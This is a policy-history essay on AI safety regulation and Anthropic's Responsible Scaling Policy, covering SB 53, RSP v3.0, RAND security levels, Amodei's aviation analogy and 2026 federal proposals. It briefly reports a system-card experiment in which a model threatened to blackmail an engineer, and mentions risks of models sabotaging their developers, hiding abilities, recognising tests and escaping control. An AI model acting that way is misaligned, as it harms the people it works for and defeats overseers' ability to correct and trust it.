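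The committee listed SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the report by Newsom's appointed experts as sources for the bill, but not company policies. Those policies could still have influenced it indirectly through SB 1047, which followed Anthropic's policy by five months and whose protocols also resemble company policies. But Wiener's staff could have taken the idea of a written safety plan from many regulated industries.

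A law that makes companies publish and follow their own frameworks is easiest to imagine where such frameworks already exist, which is probably the best argument for the GovAI and Anthropic view. Legislators in 2025 could look at a dozen examples and list the subjects they covered. The capability thresholds, the protection of model weights and the review of safeguards before release all have counterparts in company policies. The revenue test, the incident reports and the protection of whistleblowers draw less on those policies.

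Developers' safety frameworks probably influenced the European code, though the evidence is mainly that the code's tiers closely resemble the companies' thresholds. Several developers had published frameworks built around thresholds by the time the code was finished. The drafters, who described themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking, are unlikely to have ignored them. However, the EU also had its own tradition of regulating by risk.

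The same history gives a little support to the critics' fear that voluntary policies would weaken regulation. SB 1047 would have banned unreasonably risky releases in California, whereas SB 53 enforces whatever the company has written. In its letter, Anthropic praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure and avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. But in the long passage of Newsom's veto message that the committee reprinted, he never argued that company policies made SB 1047 unnecessary. The committee said the later cuts, which removed audits and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, were meant to address opponents' concerns. Those opponents included business groups that considered even the $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

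### Influence of the framework and influence of the name

The evidence for the biosafety name is much weaker. California's statute doesn't mention it, and neither do the provisions that New York and Illinois copied. Statutes tend to avoid one company's vocabulary, so the committee's 29-page analysis of SB 53 is a better place to look. It was written for legislators who needed the subject explained, and a comparison with biosafety levels could have helped them.

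They discussed biological weapons and described a classroom exercise in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. They also cited Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, which explains why the company applied ASL-3 to its most capable model, but they cited it for an experiment in which the model threatened to blackmail an engineer. They did not mention AI Safety Levels or biosafety levels.

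The analysis does contain comparisons with other fields. The governor's experts had likened AI developers to tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and cancer, and the committee repeated this to explain why developers should have to disclose their risks. The experts also recommended "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine safety, and wrote about "safety cases", the engineering term that Khlaaf and Myers West accused AI companies of loosening. California's policymakers were willing to borrow from other industries, but while a biosafety level suggests an organisation that takes precautions suited to a known hazard, the tobacco comparison suggests companies that can't be trusted to reveal one.

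The legislative committee also warned that model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models, differ so much in detail that they can create "the false impression" that some models are safer than others. This is a worry about unearned credibility, but the committee blamed uneven disclosure and did not criticize safety levels or any other borrowed name.

Even Anthropic left the comparison out of its letter. In the version the committee printed, the company described its policy as one "detailing how we evaluate and mitigate risks as our models become more capable", without mentioning levels of any kind. The letter would have been a natural place to use the biosafety name if Anthropic had thought in September 2025 that the name was what persuaded legislators. Amodei and Kaplan had both brought up biosafety when they introduced the policy to governments in the autumn of 2023.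 By the time of SB 53, several competitors shared the practice, and a comparison specific to Anthropic's policy might have weakened the claim that the whole industry already worked this way.

The optional "multiple-tiered thresholds" are the only wording in the American laws that might derive from Anthropic's levels. Whoever drafted the phrase in 2025 may well have had ASL-3 and ASL-4 in mind and wanted such a scheme to comply. OpenAI's High and Critical ratings or Google DeepMind's numbered thresholds would explain the phrase equally well. Drafting notes or interviews with Wiener's staff could show which company's scheme the drafter had in mind. In any case, the phrase allows tiered schemes without requiring them, and nothing in the statute indicates that any of them started with biosafety.

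## 2026: Anthropic stops defining future levels and compares AI with aviation

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic published a rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy that no longer defines AI Safety Levels for future models. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI with cars, airplanes and drugs, and asked for a regulator like the one that approves aircraft. The main federal proposals of that autumn did not sort models into numbered levels either.

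### Version 3.0: a company plan and an industry wish list

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) centres on a table of four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks every leading developer would have to do to keep the risk low. It said it could not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

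| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model helps an expert team make a new type of weapon | Apply protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses; advise policymakers on detecting such threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, with much stronger security |
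| People rely heavily on models that have the access and skill to carry out serious sabotage | Describe the models, the monitoring and the risk in regular reports | A strong argument that the models won't carry out such sabotage |
| Models automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, outside review | A strong argument that covers state-backed users, employees and the models themselves |

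In the last row, the recommendation covers malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including a company's chief executive. Less than a year earlier, Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its own ASL-3 security standard covered.

The new policy also requires two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that competitors' models already create much of the danger, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

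### Levels for the present only

Anthropic still uses "AI Safety Level" for the safeguards on its existing models, according to a short appendix retained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026). For future models, it found a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and preferred to describe the kind of argument a developer should make about the risk and which attackers that argument should cover.

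This change removed less than it might seem to, because Anthropic had never clearly defined its ASL-4 standards, as Williams and Freund point out in their GovAI assessment, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

A biosafety laboratory assesses risk to choose one of four published levels. Anthropic still assesses risk but stopped publishing levels in advance. The company acknowledged the main drawback, which is that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Two inspectors would probably agree on whether a BSL-3 laboratory has two self-closing doors, but they could easily disagree about whether an argument about risk is strong.

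Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives an idea of what replaces a level. Its section on the danger that a model might work against its developers runs to more than fifty pages and rests on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that shows up throughout their behaviour and that Anthropic has missed. The section also lists ways it could be wrong, for instance if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. An expert can learn far more from this section than from the label "ASL-3" and can say which claim looks weak, but a legislator with only ten minutes to read will learn less from it than from the label.

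### A level that the company declares for itself

ASL-3 remains Anthropic's own description of its safeguards. In its July policy, the company promises protections at least as strong as the current ones against known types of weapon, but adds that "specifics may change". It also undertakes to record noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, even temporary ones, generally in its next Risk Report. Outsiders could therefore wait months to learn that a safeguard had lapsed, and they would depend on the company to notice the lapse and judge it noteworthy.

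Laboratories under the NIH Guidelines must report significant violations by a set deadline, so they are less free than Anthropic to keep quiet about them. A privately funded laboratory, however, may be as free as Anthropic.

About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer does not assess the results, so a favourable review would show that Anthropic had published its reports and consulted the right people, but not that the ASL-3 safeguards had worked throughout the year.

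A Risk Report must undergo a fuller outside review only if it covers a model that has crossed the research threshold in the table's last row and it omits information an independent researcher would need. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewer. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements. These rules give outsiders a larger role than they had in 2023.

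### The end of the pause commitment

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if it could build a model before it could meet the matching safety standard. In May 2025 it still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 of the policy contains no such promise.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, because the danger to the public depends on what all the leading developers do. If one pauses while the others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

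Williams and Freund report a second reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because it would then have had to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that the most demanding security standards aren't currently achievable.

The collective action argument is plausible, but it assumes that competitors would not slow down in response to a pause, and that Anthropic's work at the frontier reduces the danger by more than its participation in the race adds. Both assumptions are hard to check, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing them. The problem was foreseeable, since Paul Christiano had warned in 2023 that not every company would adopt such policies.

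Anthropic still promises to delay in two narrower cases, both involving models that have crossed the research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

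If Anthropic and two rivals were each a few months away from such a model, and one rival had poor safeguards, neither promise would require Anthropic to delay, because it wouldn't be clearly ahead and its competitors wouldn't all be careful. A close race with a careless competitor is the case that worried Anthropic most. The company also expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether either promise applies.

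After readers asked about this, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. A company doesn't need a policy to have that freedom, but the clarification makes it harder for Anthropic to claim later that its rules prevented a pause.

### How GovAI's researchers judged the change

Williams and Freund's first reaction was "rather negative". They thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have drawn public scrutiny, and an actual pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously. They did not expect the same effect from a report in which Anthropic called the risk too high and then justified a release.

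They became more positive on closer reading. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause in practice, and its promise to do so had never been unconditional. Since October 2024, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached, or was about to reach, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They preferred an honest account of what the company would do to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and they valued the new reports, especially their coverage of models the company uses only internally.

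They remained worried that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their policies without publishing more in return. They also thought Anthropic's own reasoning implied that it should push harder for regulation.

According to Williams and Freund, some people lost trust in Anthropic because the company had made its commitment look more binding than it was. Williams and Freund agreed that Anthropic had failed to correct that impression. This is better evidence of misplaced trust than anything the critics of the biosafety name produced, because it concerns people who say they were misled. But those people had relied on a promise to pause, and nothing in this account suggests that the comparison with laboratories had persuaded them.

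### RAND's security levels

The new policy still uses a numbered scale. For the thresholds on new types of weapon and automated research, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". RAND, an American research organisation, set out five security levels in a 2024 report on protecting model weights. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep out.

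- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professional hackers who take opportunities as they find them.
- SL3: organised criminal groups and malicious insiders.
- SL4: most operations by the world's leading state hacking groups.
- SL5: the operations to which those groups give top priority.

Like the biosafety levels, and unlike Anthropic's own, RAND's scale comes from an outside organisation and any developer can use it. Like the biosafety manual, it provides no inspector to check compliance. It also measures only protection against theft and tampering, so a company could reach SL4 and still sell a model that helps its customers make weapons.

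Williams and Freund equate SL4 with the old policy's ASL-4 security standard. Anthropic had committed to that standard and now presents it as something the whole industry should meet. The company may have found it easier to keep a scale for security than for AI risk in general because attackers can at least be ranked by skill and resources. Anthropic had already said in 2025 that dangerous abilities don't fall naturally into levels.

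### A threshold that moved, and that Anthropic then reached

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times between April and July 2026. Two of the revisions changed the threshold for automated AI research, which has been difficult to define. In February, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers could take that to mean either that AI improves twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In April, Anthropic said it meant the first.

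The July policy uses an example to explain what it means to "double the rate of progress". If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of computing three times as useful, training becomes 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an increase of about 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling the number of researchers might achieve much less, because they could run short of computing power or good ideas.

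Anthropic also decided in July that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were no faster than before, even if AI tools were greatly speeding up research. This could happen if something else, such as a shortage of chips, slowed research down by as much. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of rapid self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next.

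The May revision lowered the damage threshold for new types of weapon. The February version covered weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the May version covers weapons whose effects would be comparable to the pandemic's or worse. But the model must also be able to do the work of one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

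On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the research threshold (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this claim on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research and the earlier statement concerns a single model.

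This threshold derives from AI R&D-5, which in 2025 called for ASL-4 safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic might have announced such a step as a move to a new level, which a newspaper could have put in a headline. The news in 2026 appeared in an amendment to a share prospectus, which gave no level number.

### Cars, airplanes and drugs

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency rules were the right approach while the dangers were still unclear, but that this period was over. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments and companies. He thought the best analogy for AI was now "cars, airplanes, or drugs", which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated.

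He therefore wanted a regulator modelled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Models above a certain threshold of computing power would have to pass tests by a qualified third party in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The tester would be either an agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

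The essay discusses biological weapons, defences against disease and the approval of medicines, but it doesn't mention biosafety or AI Safety Levels. It refers to the Responsible Scaling Policy only in a footnote, where Amodei uses it to warn legislators that a fixed list of requirements for future models can miss some of the biggest dangers while trivial items take up 95% of the effort. Anthropic had given much the same reason for dropping its future levels.

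The two comparisons suggest quite different systems of control.

| | Biosafety level | Approval of an aircraft in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | How people handle an agent inside a laboratory | The design of an aircraft, and then each aircraft built |
| Who decides | Usually the laboratory | The FAA, which delegates some of the checking to manufacturers' staff |
| Measured standard | No failure rate | For large airliners, roughly one catastrophic failure of a system per billion flight hours at most |
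| If the standard isn't met | Depends on separate rules | The FAA can refuse approval or ground the aircraft |

Aviation suits Amodei's purpose better than biosafety levels do, because he was asking for an outside authority that can refuse permission, and a biosafety level doesn't imply one. The closest equivalent in biosafety is the Federal Select Agent Program, but few people outside the field have heard of it.

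Readers could also infer too much from the aviation comparison. The FAA relied heavily on Boeing employees when it approved the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people before the agency grounded the aircraft in March 2019. FAA approvals also rest on long, detailed lists of requirements, the approach Amodei considers premature for AI. Those lists reflect decades of accidents, and AI has no comparable record.

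Drugs are also an awkward example because, later in the same essay, Amodei complains that drug regulators take seven to eight years and assume that most new medicines will fail. He wants them to move faster as AI improves drug development. He evidently wants AI regulation to include a drug regulator's power to refuse approval, but with faster decisions.

An AI model can cause harm inside the company building it, before any customer uses it, and biosafety is still a better comparison than aviation for that risk. Laboratories take precautions during the work, whereas aircraft approval mainly protects passengers once a design enters service. Amodei's proposal in June was mostly about release.

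Anthropic had already compared AI with aviation in 2023, when he used the comparison to explain how a company could match its precautions to the danger. In 2026 he used it to ask for a government veto. This change doesn't show that he thought the biosafety name had failed. He expects to need another comparison, perhaps soon, because he thinks the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes.

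### The White House accord: layers of checking

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's "four layers" of controls and audits. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, including for biosecurity risks. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an independent outsider checks it again, and a board committee oversees the other three layers.

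All four layers apply to every frontier model at the same time, while biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels become stricter as the danger grows. As Mascellino describes it, the accord deals with who checks the safeguards, which the 2023 levels largely left to Anthropic, and does not specify which safeguards a more dangerous model needs.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) described its terms similarly in the Axios article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

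### Anthropic's leaked bill: one high threshold

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Those figures match the ones in California's law. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

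Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court in Washington. Independent evaluators would register with the department and report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The developer could pay the evaluators, provided the fee didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

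Published accounts of the draft describe only this one threshold for blocking a model, with no levels. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that $999 million in damage and 49 deaths would apparently be acceptable. The same joke could be made about any threshold, but it is a stronger criticism of this bill because the bill is all-or-nothing. A graded scheme could require extra safeguards for a model that might kill 40 people and forbid the release of one that might kill 4,000.

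Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports their objections. The journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote that Anthropic's draft made it much harder to block a model and set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

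The objection about evaluators is persuasive, partly because the draft falls short of what Amodei asked for. In June he wanted the government to authorise and inspect private testers. He also included automated research among the four areas that could justify blocking a model, but it is not one of the three dangers in the draft. The court procedure is easier to defend, since he asked for protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions. But a court case takes time, and the government could bring one only once the danger was imminent.

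An Anthropic spokesperson told the press that the draft contained proposals the company had been making openly since June. After several days of criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. The planned change doesn't address the complaints about evaluators or about how hard it would be to block a model.

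### Amodei's five principles

Amodei proposed a broader law on November 30. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) names five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of development. None refers to a scale of levels.

Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that companies would have to assess risks whenever they start to develop a model or want to use one internally, so the proposal now covers internal work as well as release. Auditors would stage mock cyberattacks to test how well a company protects its model weights. Evaluators would have access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic has already begun working with some evaluators.

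Amodei also wants the government to block new models that reach "certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This is the central rule of Anthropic's 2023 policy, but without numbered levels and with the government enforcing it. OpenAI's leaders published a similar proposal a few hours later, in which developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before going beyond "successive capability thresholds". "Successive" implies a series, so OpenAI came closer than Amodei to describing ordered levels, though it had never adopted Anthropic's.

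Nine months after it dropped its commitment to pause, Anthropic also slowed down voluntarily. Deutscher reports that it delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and that OpenAI took a similar step. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN story (Eadicicco, 2026), describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Training and release are different stages, and Anthropic may have delayed both. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and says he aims to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period.

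His principles are an outline rather than a bill. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*, a newsletter post of December 3, that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. A different majority will therefore decide whether any of the principles become law.
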